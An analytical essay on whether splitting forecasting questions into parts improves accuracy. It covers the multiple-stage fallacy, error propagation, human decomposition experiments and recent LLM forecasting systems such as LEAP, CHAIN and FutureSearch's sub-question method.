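In a simplified case, a candidate faces six stages and is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the race, the chance of passing any given stage is 50%, and multiplying six of those together gives 1.6%. The correct chance of passing all six is 27%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the candidate is strong (0.5 × 0.9⁶). Passing the first stage is good evidence of strength, so it raises the chance of passing the second to 82%. After four passes, the chance of passing both remaining stages is 81%.

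The multiplication rule works for linked events like these if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. It fails when a forecaster, or a model answering a sub-question on its own, leaves out that condition.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls Silver's forecast an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy". Another copy of *multiple stage fallacy* quotes him as adding that people's probabilities tend to drift towards the middle, so anyone can lower a forecast by listing more stages. Ten steps with a true probability of 97% each multiply to 74%. Someone who is reluctant to go above 90%, and so gives each step 90%, gets 35%.

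A chain also gives too low a probability if it includes only one of several routes to the event. The banana chain covers only the fungus. If all other causes together have a 4% chance of ending the Cavendish's majority when the fungus does not, the total probability is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04, or about 0.13, which is about two fifths higher than the chain's forecast.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defends this kind of chain, which he had used to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. He argues that people who estimate a large, uncertain thing directly have little to base the estimate on, and that listing the steps makes them think through each one and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to assume that plans will go smoothly.

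Kaufman and Yudkowsky are worried about opposite errors, and both occur. Listing the steps of a plan helps someone who would otherwise overlook ways it could fail and be too optimistic. But someone who already has those risks in mind may count the same doubt several times by listing them, and become too pessimistic. A few famous examples can't show which error is more common.

### Weighting scenarios

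The second formula is the law of total probability. For two scenarios, it is

P = p q₁ + (1 − p) q₂

where p is the probability of the first scenario, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the event in the first and second scenarios. Suppose p is 0.5, q₁ is 0.7 and q₂ is 0.3. The forecast is 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50.

Now suppose that each of the three estimates has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 0.10. An error in p matters only to the extent that the scenarios differ, so it counts with a weight of q₁ − q₂, or 0.4. Errors in q₁ and q₂ count with weights of p and 1 − p, both 0.5. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, and the typical error of the forecast is approximately

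0.10 × √(0.4² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.081

This is better than a direct estimate with an error of 0.10. The split works like an average here, because the errors in q₁ and q₂ partly cancel.

If the errors in q₁ and q₂ are fully correlated, nothing cancels. Both are too high or too low by the same amount, so together they count with a weight of 1:

0.10 × √(0.4² + 1²) = 0.108

The split forecast is now worse than the direct estimate, because it keeps all of the original error and adds error from p. The two are equally accurate when the errors in q₁ and q₂ have a correlation of 0.68.

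Even the favourable case lowers the expected Brier score by only 0.0034. With the spread in score differences assumed earlier, a study would need about 11,000 questions to detect a gain of that size reliably.

The choice of scenario also matters. If q₁ is 1 and q₂ is 0, the scenario merely rewords the original question, and p is as hard to estimate as P. If q₁ and q₂ are equal, the scenario has no bearing on the event. A good scenario has a probability the forecaster can estimate well and makes the remaining question easier. More scenarios give more errors a chance to cancel, but each scenario needs its own estimate. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) analyses this trade-off, focusing on how informative the split is and how precisely people can estimate the outcome in each scenario.

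Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) presented splitting as a way to control random error, the part of a judgement that would come out differently if the same person made it again. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, they derived a formula for calculating a split estimate's random error from the characteristics of its parts, and compared that error with the error of a direct estimate.

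An experiment with people supports this use. In *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) asked graduate business students 32 general knowledge questions. The students judged some probabilities directly. For others, they gave probabilities involving a related event, and the researchers combined these with a formula. The split judgements changed less when the students repeated the questionnaire, and they were more accurate on a quadratic score, which is in the same family as the Brier score.

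With a language model, averaging repeated direct answers is an easy alternative to splitting, because separately sampled replies don't influence each other. People usually remember their earlier answers, so splitting is more useful to them for getting several partly independent judgements. The students' results therefore don't show that a model would gain more from splitting than from repeated sampling.

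### Why one model's estimates may err together

When one model estimates every part, it relies on the same training data each time. If that data includes many alarming articles about the banana fungus and few about attempts to breed resistant plants, the model may overstate the danger both in the scenario where the fungus reaches Ecuador and in the one where it does not.

A general tendency to give high or low numbers would also affect every part. PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities in Pratt and colleagues' tests, and a tendency like that makes the result of a long chain far too low. It would also lower q₁ and q₂ together, which is the case where splitting into scenarios does worse than a direct estimate.

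When a model answers all the sub-questions in a single reply, a vivid account of ruined plantations could also raise every later estimate. Asking each sub-question in a separate request prevents this, but the answers still draw on the same training data. Using different models would reduce that overlap, although developers train many models on much of the same text.

Researchers can measure a shared lean if the sub-questions have outcomes of their own. If a model assigns a probability of 90% to many different steps and 80% of them happen, recalibrating each step before multiplying would change a five-step forecast from 59% to the correct 33%. Recalibrating only the final forecast is less effective, because 59% could come from five steps at 90% or a single step at 59%, and the two may need different corrections.

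### What happened when people split estimates of quantities

Errors in quantities combine in the same way as errors in a chain, except that quantities can exceed 1. If two quantities are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Suppose each of four quantities is typically off by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 4, and if they all go the same way, by a factor of 16. Compared with a direct estimate that is off by a factor of 10, splitting would be more accurate if the errors are independent and less accurate if they all go the same way.

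The early experiments were encouraging. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon gave 151 students up to five questions with known answers. Half of each class answered directly, while the rest estimated parts of the answer, which the researchers combined. To estimate how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969, for example, the second group estimated the population, the share who smoked, how much each smoker used, how many cigarettes make up a pound and how much tobacco was exported.

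In one group of students, the median direct answer to the tobacco question was off by a factor of 103, and the median split answer by a factor of 2.1. In the other two groups, splitting reduced the median error from a factor of 18 to 7.4 and from 9.0 to 5.7. Splitting made almost no difference on the easiest question, the number of American families, because the direct answers were already within a factor of 1.4. Across all questions and groups, the split version did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in one.

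MacGregor and Armstrong (*Judgmental Decomposition*, 1994) suspected that most of the benefit of splitting an estimate came from avoiding huge, unfamiliar numbers. They had 280 people estimate ten quantities. The table shows the typical factor by which the answers were off, where 1 means a perfect answer.

| Quantity (United States unless stated) | True value | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
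| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
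| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting improved estimates for five of the six large numbers, although the gains for shoes and trousers were not statistically significant. It worsened estimates for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the improvement for large numbers as roughly twentyfold, but they subtracted one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold. The typical error for small numbers, also calculated by division, grew by about half, not by the 458% they report.

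Splitting can fail when the parts are as hard to estimate as the whole. In the worst result, people estimated immigration from Argentina by first estimating parts that included the US population, and their answers for each part varied as widely as the direct answers did. Splitting improved estimates of world wheat production because the parts were easier to estimate than the total.

The experiment also measured confidence. People who answered directly expected 38.9% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but 10.9% did. With the split version, they expected 32.6% and got 9.0%. Their overconfidence fell from 28.0 to 23.6 points entirely because they became less confident. Splitting slightly reduced the share of close answers, and its benefit was mainly in preventing enormous errors.

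MacGregor later reviewed this research in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001). Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) report in *Forecasting Principles* that the review covered 15 tests from three studies and found that splitting a judgement into parts reduced error by 42% when uncertainty was high.

### How much of this applies to forecasts of events

A direct estimate of car accidents can be wrong by a factor of 93 because most people have no intuition for numbers in the tens of millions. A probability lies between 0 and 1, and few forecasters would give a 30% event a 0.3% chance, so splitting an ordinary yes/no question into parts has less room to improve the estimate. Very rare events may be an exception, since one in ten thousand and one in a million are as hard to picture as large numbers.

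*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a forum post, makes a related objection, quoting a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues that found few studies had compared split forecasts with a control group. In some of the successes, people extrapolated a series of past figures by estimating the trend and the seasonal pattern separately, which is a different task from multiplying the probabilities of several events.

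A commenter on the post adds that asking people to split a question makes them think longer, so some of the benefit may come from the extra effort. Tests on language models have the same problem unless the split and unsplit versions use the same amount of computation.

The post proposes an experiment in which four forecasters would share 70 forecasts, spending 20 minutes on each and splitting half of them into parts. This would fit into six hours, but the sample is far too small. With 35 forecasts of each kind and the spread in Brier scores assumed earlier, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.11, which is much larger than anyone should expect from splitting.

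### Naming the parts of an event

Splitting can change a judgement before anyone combines numbers. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. People tend to judge death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" as more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Tversky and Koehler use the term "unpacking" for describing an event in more detail like this.

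In the theory, each description has a level of support, s, which reflects the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose "the Cavendish loses its majority" has a support of 1 and "the Cavendish keeps its majority" has a support of 5. The judged probability of a loss is then 1/6, or 17%. This probability can change without any new facts about bananas. Naming possible causes of a loss, such as the fungus, a shift in tastes and new trade rules, might raise the support for a loss to 1.6 and its probability to 1.6/6.6, or 24%. Naming ways for the Cavendish to survive, such as quarantines and resistant plants, might instead raise the support for survival to 8 and lower the probability of a loss to 1/9, or 11%.

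Tversky and Koehler tested whether this effect occurs because people take the longer description as a hint that the listed causes are important. They asked each person to estimate what percentage of couples had a certain number of children, with that number set by the last digit of the person's telephone number. The average estimates for the different numbers added up to more than 100%, even though the digit was plainly arbitrary. The effect was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities.

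The theory implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that (*The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*). In Pratt and colleagues' study, PaLM 2's forecasts for an event and its opposite also did not add up to 100%.

Unpacking and the multiple-stage problem push forecasts in opposite directions. Listing ways an event could happen tends to raise its estimated probability, while listing the steps it requires tends to lower it. If a model behaves as people do, whoever writes the sub-questions can move the forecast without adding information. Karger and colleagues' step-by-step prompt partly guards against this by asking for reasons on both sides. To check a model for unpacking, an evaluator could ask for the probabilities of the whole event and each of its non-overlapping parts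 in separate requests, then compare the sum of the parts with the whole.

### When splitting should help

MacGregor advises splitting an estimate only if you can judge the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest a test in which several people estimate the target directly and others estimate the parts. If the direct answers vary less than the recombined ones, the direct method is better.

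A developer could run the same test on a model by sampling ten answers to the direct question and ten to the split version. This would measure only random error, so the developer would also need questions with known outcomes to detect any bias that all the samples share.

The parts are most likely to be easier to estimate than the whole when they draw on different information, especially if someone can look up one of the numbers. In the tests on quantities, people wasted effort guessing the US population, which any almanac lists. For the banana question, a record of how fast the fungus has spread between countries would improve the estimate for the first link more than another paragraph of reasoning would. Later links, such as whether growers will have a resistant variety in time, may be no easier to estimate than the original question.

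Who does the splitting also matters. Armstrong and colleagues had 11 people break down two problems themselves and gave another 11 a ready-made breakdown. Those who made their own did worse on both, although the differences were not statistically significant in such a small group. A model that generates its own sub-questions has the same difficulty, and an awkward split can turn a familiar question into several unfamiliar ones.

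MacGregor also recommends splitting the same problem in more than one way and combining the results. One forecast for the Cavendish could trace the spread of the fungus step by step, and another could start from how often a dominant crop variety has lost its market within ten years. These forecasts are less likely to share errors than two built on the same scenario. If they come out at 9% and 30%, the gap is also a sign that at least one of them has left something out.

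## Forecasting systems that answer sub-questions separately

Schoenegger and colleagues tested single prompts, so a model that broke a forecast into parts did all the work in one reply. A forecasting system can instead give each part to a separate call, a new request in which the model sees only what the developer passes on. The developer can then use either a model or a formula to combine the answers. Either way, answers produced in parallel can contradict each other, as Yang, Guo and colleagues observe in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025).

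### Sub-questions answered without the main question

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tested sub-questions on 500 yes/no questions about events in late 2025. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. An agent (a model that can search the web and read pages) researches the main question, using GPT-5.
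2. Another agent writes three to five sub-questions, though its prompt allows as few as one.
3. GPT-5 researches and forecasts each sub-question without seeing the main question.
4. Gemini 3 Pro reads all the research and the sub-forecasts, then gives the final probability.

Each sub-question has to be clear on its own, differ from the others and have an answer that isn't almost certain. For the banana question, one sub-question might be whether officials will confirm the fungus in at least six of the ten largest exporting countries by the end of 2032. A forecaster who doesn't know that the answer will be used in a forecast about the Cavendish can't adjust the answer to fit a view of the Cavendish.

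Gemini estimates, without a formula, what a 40% chance of wide spread implies for the main question, because the sub-questions don't have to form a chain or cover every scenario. Its prompt includes an instruction not to anchor too much on the sub-forecasts.

Gemini also forecast the same 500 questions from the first step's research alone. The Brier score was 0.141 without sub-questions and 0.132 with them. All of this gain came from calibration, as the reliability term, where lower is better, fell from 0.026 to 0.008. Resolution worsened slightly, from 0.091 to 0.083.

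Recalibrating the original forecasts might have improved them as much as the sub-questions did, with almost no extra work. Removing all their miscalibration would have lowered their score to about 0.115, and removing half of it would have beaten the score achieved with sub-questions. Part of the miscalibration was probably a lean towards "yes". On the full set of 1,499 questions, the tested models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. For a model averaging 37%, subtracting eight points from every forecast would improve the score by about 0.006, two thirds of the improvement from the sub-questions.

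The split into calibration and resolution is noisy. Without sub-questions, the same pair of models had a reliability of 0.013 on the full set, half the figure for the 500 questions. The overall gain is uncertain too. Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 500 questions at random, and forecasts with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the samples. They call the improvement significant, but this falls just short of the usual 95% standard even for a one-sided test. With the spread in score differences assumed earlier, 500 questions are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.016 or more.

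The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. The forecasts with sub-questions drew on several extra rounds of research, which GPT-5 did two days after the original round, or up to six days after for some retries. Two days of news probably mattered little, since most questions had weeks to run, but the extra research could have mattered a lot, and no control gave the unsplit forecast the same amount. Bosse and colleagues present the result mainly as a sign that more effort improves forecasts on their questions, which is a fair reading. It's a little odd that new information would improve calibration but not resolution, though the differences are too small for this to matter much.

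### One call for each piece of evidence

LEAP (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) splits the evidence instead of the question. An agent first collects the evidence, which then stays fixed. LEAP then sets a prior, a probability that ignores this evidence. The prior comes from past data where a reliable series exists, and otherwise from a model call given only the question or from a neutral default.

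Next, one call per item of evidence reads the question and that item alone. It doesn't make a forecast. It describes how strongly the item supports or opposes each possible answer, and a program converts the description into a likelihood ratio: how much more probable this evidence would be if the answer were true than if it were false. The program then applies Bayes' rule. For an answer that is either true or false, and leaving out some adjustments, the rule is

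log odds after = log odds before + Σ log(likelihood ratio)

LEAP gives strong support a ratio of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Suppose the prior for the banana question is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. One strongly supporting report multiplies the odds by 5.7 and raises the probability to 39%. A second raises it to 78%.

If both reports describe the same survey of infected plantations, 39% is the better figure, because the second report adds no new evidence. LEAP therefore has the model name the source behind the item in each call, and keeps only one item per source. It also asks the model the same question up to ten times for each item, and reduces the item's effect if the answers disagree.

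Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single call that read all the same evidence at once. Of their 347 tasks, 157 were forecasts and the rest were research puzzles with known answers, mostly rewritten as multiple-choice questions. LEAP was more accurate with all five models tested, but it had a better Brier score with only three. With Grok 4.20 Fast the score improved from 0.297 to 0.192, while with DeepSeek-V3.2 it worsened from 0.231 to 0.237.

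The more informative tests used GPT-5.4 mini on 60 of the tasks and gave the single call some of LEAP's advantages.

| Method | Tokens per task | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 5,733 | 0.2689 | 0.1840 |
| One call with LEAP's prior | 6,521 | 0.2510 | 0.1508 |
| Average of two calls with LEAP's prior | 11,753 | 0.2497 | 0.1471 |
| Averaging in place of Bayes' rule | – | 0.2389 | 0.1117 |
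| LEAP, one reading per item | 5,869 | 0.2215 | 0.1219 |
| LEAP in full | 11,508 | 0.2057 | 0.0876 |

Access to the prior explains 0.018 of LEAP's 0.063 advantage, and a second call explains almost none. A gap of 0.044 remains when the single-call method has the same prior and uses about as many tokens. Averaging the evidence instead of multiplying ratios gives nearly half of the full gain, so the formula seems to matter.

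But the formula needs a sensible starting point. Without the prior, LEAP scored 0.2808, worse than one ordinary call. Without grouping sources, it scored 0.2299 and its calibration error rose to 0.1578, which is consistent with repeated reports making it overconfident.

Sixty tasks is a small sample for such fine distinctions. Even with the modest spread assumed earlier for two prompts, a sample this size can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.046 or more, and fewer than sixty tasks count towards the Brier score because it excludes those with numerical answers. The scores are also hard to judge on their own because the paper averages the squared errors over the answer options. On that scale, giving four options equal probability scores 0.1875, which is better than full LEAP's 0.2057. LEAP's score is good only if most of the questions had two or three options.

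A practical advantage, whatever the scores, is that a user can remove an item, rerun the formula and see how the forecast changes. Chen and colleagues show this for a question about the highest price of Apple shares on January 23, 2026, which turned out to be $249.41. The prior, based on the last seven daily highs, was centred on $250.74. LEAP excluded an analyst's target of $190, which was not an estimate of the next day's price, and arrived at $250.16, further from the actual high than the single call's $249.00.

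In the same record, one of the most influential items of evidence was the previous daily high, also $250.74, so the system seems to have counted recent prices twice, once in the prior and again as evidence. Grouping can't catch this because it compares items of evidence only with each other.

### A running record of the evidence

The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, has the model combine the evidence itself. The system works in up to ten steps. At each step, the model chooses an action, such as a web search, and rewrites a short record of its current view: a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. Although the system is called Bayesian, it doesn't use a formula to update the probability from one step to the next.

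The researcher tested the record by running the same search system without it on 400 ForecastBench questions. Each score in the table comes from averaging five separate runs per question, with no recalibration. Scores are on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

| Model | Without the record | Change with the record | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
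| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.002 |

The record helped both Gemini models, mostly on questions from prediction markets, where the prompt included the current price. On those questions, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 78.9 to 84.2. Submitting the market price unchanged would have scored about 81.5, so about half of the gain only brought the model up to the level of the price already in its prompt.

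Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts also varied less between runs with the record. The standard deviation on market questions fell from 0.094 to 0.030. This can't explain much of the roughly 0.020 improvement in the Brier score on these questions, because the system averages five runs, and after averaging, a standard deviation of 0.094 adds only about 0.002 to the score. The record may instead have led to better searches or a better reading of the results, but the experiment can't separate the two.

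Keeping only the latest record and search result, instead of the whole history, did not clearly lower scores. On 92 questions that both versions completed, the version that kept less scored 2.4 points higher, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.4, so a good summary may be enough for the next step.

Averaging runs helps for the same reason it helps with direct answers, and here each run also finds its own evidence. One question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Most runs gave weight to President Trump's order to rename the Gulf of Mexico. One run found that the site used fixed map images, which take a long time to replace, and ended at 28%. The five runs averaged 57%, and the site did not make the change in time. The average scored 0.32. The 28% forecast scored much better, at 0.08, but nobody could have known beforehand to trust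 that run, and a run picked at random would have scored worse than the average, at about 0.36 on average.

In preliminary tests, a simple average also beat AIA Forecaster's method, in which a final model call reads the reasoning from all the runs. Adjusting the numbers further achieved little. The paper tested pulling the averaged forecasts towards 50%, but the fitted amount was zero. Recalibration produced no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it produced small gains for Kimi K2.5 in early tests.

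### When Bayes' rule did worse

An experiment in the same paper seems to contradict LEAP. It used Bayes' rule to update a prior with the search results that the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster had gathered on 80 questions. Gemini 3 Flash rated how typical each result would be if the event were going to happen and, in a separate call, how typical it would be if it were not. The ratio of the two ratings served as the likelihood ratio.

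The prior alone scored 63.1 on the Brier Index. When Flash rated each result without seeing earlier ones, the score after the update was still 63.1. Giving Flash a summary of the earlier evidence raised the best score to 65.7. The model's own running forecasts scored 70.4 on the same evidence. The corresponding Brier scores are about 0.136 for the prior, 0.117 for the best formula and 0.088 for the model.

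The formula even had an advantage, because the researcher tuned it on the test questions themselves. The tuning set a constant factor that weakened each update, since search results overlap. For ratings made without any context, the best factor was 0.05, which removed nearly all of the ratings' effect.

Several differences could explain why the formula did better in one study and worse in the other. LEAP requires judging whether an item supports an answer, which is probably easier than judging how typical a page of search results would be if the event were going to happen. LEAP also removes duplicate sources instead of reducing the weight of all the evidence. Finally, LEAP was compared with a single reading by a small model, whereas the other study's formula was compared with a stronger system that chose its own searches and revised its view after each one. A formula is more likely to help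 when the model is bad at combining evidence.

### What 39 supporting and opposing chains can do

A formula can also produce confidence that nobody should have. CHAIN, the system that Liu, Wang and colleagues present in *CHAIN* (2026), extracts statements such as "A causes B" and "B prevents C" from news and links them into chains that end at the event in question. Each chain gets a confidence between 0 and 1, which is lower for weak links and for old or indirect evidence. CHAIN combines the chains on each side with a rule called Noisy-OR:

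p = 1 − Π(1 − c)

where c is the confidence of each chain. The rule treats every chain as an independent way for the event to come about, so one success is enough.

The paper's example question is whether IBM will launch a product called "Sovereign Core" by the end of February 2026. CHAIN found 34 chains for and 5 against. Its causal estimate was 0.99999, and forecasts with that probability should be wrong about once in 100,000 questions.

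This can happen even when the individual chains are weak. If each chain had a confidence of only 0.3, ten of them would give a combined confidence of 97%, and 34 would give 99.9995%. The five opposing chains would reach 83%, and CHAIN's rule for weighing the two sides would still return 99.997%. But if the 34 supporting chains amounted to only three independent ones, and the five opposing chains to one, the same rule would return 72%.

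CHAIN removes near-duplicates by dropping a chain that shares too many of its links with a stronger chain on the same side. But two chains with different links can still come from the same press release or depend on the same assumption about IBM's plans.

The final forecast was a more reasonable 84%, because CHAIN takes a weighted average of the causal estimate and the model's own. The model's own estimate, from the same evidence, was 60%, and the causal estimate got 60% of the weight: 0.6 × 0.99999 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.84. IBM did launch the product, but that is very little evidence about whether 0.99999 was justified. With these weights, the forecast would have been 60% even if the model's own estimate had been 0%.

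Over eight sets of questions, CHAIN had a better Brier score than all 13 alternatives with each of three models from 2024 or early 2025. The Noisy-OR formula probably accounts for a minor share of the improvement. With DeepSeek-V3 on four of the sets, direct answers averaged 0.244, CHAIN averaged 0.179, and CHAIN without Noisy-OR averaged 0.192. The model had evidence when it used CHAIN but not when it answered directly, so the difference between those scores also reflects access to evidence.

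The alternatives include a plain step-by-step prompt, so the paper is another test of written reasoning on event forecasts. On those four sets, Liu and colleagues found that the step-by-step prompt improved every model's average Brier score, by 0.023 to 0.026. On the other four, it improved GPT-4o mini's average by 0.006 and worsened Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 0.014. These results are more encouraging than most of the earlier comparisons but no more consistent.

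### Can a model name the questions that matter?

FutureSearch's method depends on the agent writing useful sub-questions before anyone has made a forecast. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can identify in advance the sub-questions their forecasts will depend on. They define a crux as a sub-question that separate runs of a model answer differently, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. For example, runs might disagree about whether Frontier Airlines will go bankrupt because some treat a rival's recent bankruptcy as a warning and others don't. Frontier's cash position wouldn't explain the disagreement if every run assumed the airline had enough cash.

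The researchers asked models to predict the cruxes, then identified the actual cruxes by comparing many finished forecasts in pairs. They took up to 25 cruxes from each list, grouped those with the same meaning and counted the groups that contained cruxes from both lists. Larger groups are more likely to contain cruxes from both lists by chance, so the researchers also shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual" to see how much overlap chance would produce.

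The predictions did worse than the shuffle. For 59 college basketball games, 13.4% of groups were shared, compared with 39.2% after shuffling. For 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. Missing information can't explain the basketball result, because the model making the predictions had the same scouting reports that were used for the forecasts. Asking for more specific cruxes didn't fix the problem.

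A result below the shuffle means that the two lists tended to cover different subjects, not that the predicted questions were useless. A question on which all runs agree can still be worth researching, since the runs may all be wrong. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally, whether it would move a forecast by one point or thirty, and used mostly small models.

Identifying the cruxes from one finished forecast came closer, with 18.8% of groups shared on the basketball games, compared with 25.1% after shuffling. On the Metaculus questions it did about as well as chance, as a random sample of the actual cruxes would. For someone designing a system like FutureSearch's, this suggests making several quick forecasts first, then researching the points where they disagree.

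*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the answers to a model's sub-questions move other people's forecasts. The researchers gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with up to ten news articles for each. For each question, the model had to write a sub-question that would be answered within a given 30-day period. Another model later looked up the answer and its date, and the researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before and after that date.

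They measure the value of a sub-question as the uncertainty it is expected to remove:

value = H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀)

Here p is the market's probability before the sub-question resolves, q is the chance that it resolves "yes", and p₁ and p₀ are the market's probabilities after a "yes" and a "no". H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at certainty. A sub-question has no value if the market's probability would be the same after either answer. Since only one of the two answers occurs, Dai and colleagues estimate the average value of sub-questions for each model from the size of the actual price changes. Sub-questions too vague to resolve score zero.

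The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for dates picked at random. For a market at 50%, those scores correspond to moves of about seven and five points. Prices move all the time, so most of the apparent effect of a sub-question's answer may be ordinary drift. Stronger models still wrote more valuable sub-questions, with a correlation of 0.90 between score and general capability. On average, the better models' sub-questions also helped other forecasters predict the final outcome.

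### Earlier designs for decisions

Earlier work on decisions also proposed having a model judge the parts and a formula combine them. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of where to build charging stations for electric cars. OpenAI's o1 gave some locations the same probability although their circumstances differed, which doesn't help a planner choose between them.

BIRD first has the model list factors that could affect the decision, such as traffic or access, along with their possible values. The model does this without seeing a particular site, so that it can't choose factors to fit a conclusion. It then judges 128 random combinations of values on a seven-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which the program converts to percentages. From these judgements, the program estimates a probability pⱼ for each value of each factor and combines them:

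P = Π pⱼ / (Π pⱼ + Π(1 − pⱼ))

Two factors at 75% each combine to give 90%, and three give 96%. This is Bayes' rule with a 50% prior and independent factors, so overlapping factors could inflate the result, as overlapping chains do in CHAIN. BIRD partly guards against this because the program fits all the pⱼ together to the model's judgements of whole combinations of factors. If two factors carry much the same information, the fit can give each of them less influence.

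For a real site, the model only identifies which values apply. When the description doesn't specify a factor, BIRD averages over that factor's possible values. Feng and colleagues report that BIRD's probabilities agreed with human judgements in 30% more cases than probabilities the models gave directly. When the task was to choose an answer, BIRD also did better than step-by-step prompts on several reasoning benchmarks. Agreement with people is weaker evidence than a comparison with actual outcomes, since people and the model could make the same mistakes.

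*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) takes the model through several steps based on decision theory, in which the best action is the one with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The paper reports accuracy up to 40% higher than competing methods.

Suppose a grower can replant with a resistant variety and earn a certain 60, or keep the Cavendish and earn 100 if the fungus stays away and nothing if it arrives. Keeping the Cavendish earns more on average as long as the chance of the fungus is below 40%. Forecasts of 10% and 35% therefore lead to the same choice, while forecasts of 38% and 42% lead to opposite choices. Accuracy in choosing actions, like yes/no accuracy, can hide large differences between forecasts.

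LEAP and the failed Bayesian update are the closest later tests of BIRD's approach, and both include questions with real outcomes. They test forecasts rather than choices between actions, and their results conflict.

### Who combines the parts

The designs differ in who does the combining, and the experiments differ in how well they isolate it.

| Design | Who combines | What the comparison holds fixed | What else changes |
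|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's sub-questions | Model | Original research, final model | Extra and later research |
| LEAP | Formula | Evidence and model; prior and tokens in the controls | Each call sees one item |
| Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster's record | Model | Model, tools, number of runs | Which searches the model makes |
| Bayes' rule on the same searches | Formula | Evidence and its order | How the model rates evidence |
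| CHAIN against direct answers | Formula, then a weighted mix with the model | Questions and model | Evidence, context, number of calls |

LEAP has the strictest controls, but even they change two things at once. The model reads the items separately instead of together, and a formula replaces the model's own conclusion. The version that averages the evidence helps separate the two effects. Its results suggest that reading items separately helps on its own and that multiplying ratios adds to the gain, at least for a small model.

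When a formula combines the answers, the developer must also make choices that would otherwise be left implicitly to a model: how strong "strong support" is, which sources count as the same and where the prior comes from. LEAP was not very sensitive to the first choice. Halving the strength of all the evidence worsened its score from 0.206 to 0.217, and doubling it worsened the score to 0.214. The other two choices mattered more. A model that reads everything together may account for two articles repeating the same survey, but its forecast won't show whether it did.

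FutureSearch's experiment would need one more condition to show what splitting the questions contributes. A third set of forecasts could use all the research gathered for the sub-questions, without the sub-questions or their probabilities. If it also scored 0.132, the gain would come from the research and not from splitting the questions. A fair comparison would also recalibrate all three sets of forecasts.

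## How written reasoning raises confidence in an answer

In Schoenegger and colleagues' tests, a step-by-step prompt moved forecasts further from 50%. Written reasoning also raises a model's confidence in its answers to factual questions, where the cause is easier to see because researchers can read the probability the model assigns to each token of its answer.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. When it answers directly, it predicts the name from the question alone, and might give "Canberra" a probability of 70% and "Sydney" 30%. When it answers step by step, it predicts the name from the question and everything it has written so far. The reply might begin "The capital is usually the largest city", which raises "Sydney" to 50%. Adding "Australia's largest city is Sydney" raises it to 90%, and adding "So the capital is" raises it to 99%. The probability rises because the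 text makes "Sydney" easier to predict, even though the model has learned nothing new about Australia. A reply that argued for Canberra would have raised "Canberra" to 99% in the same way.

The overall probability of an answer is

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

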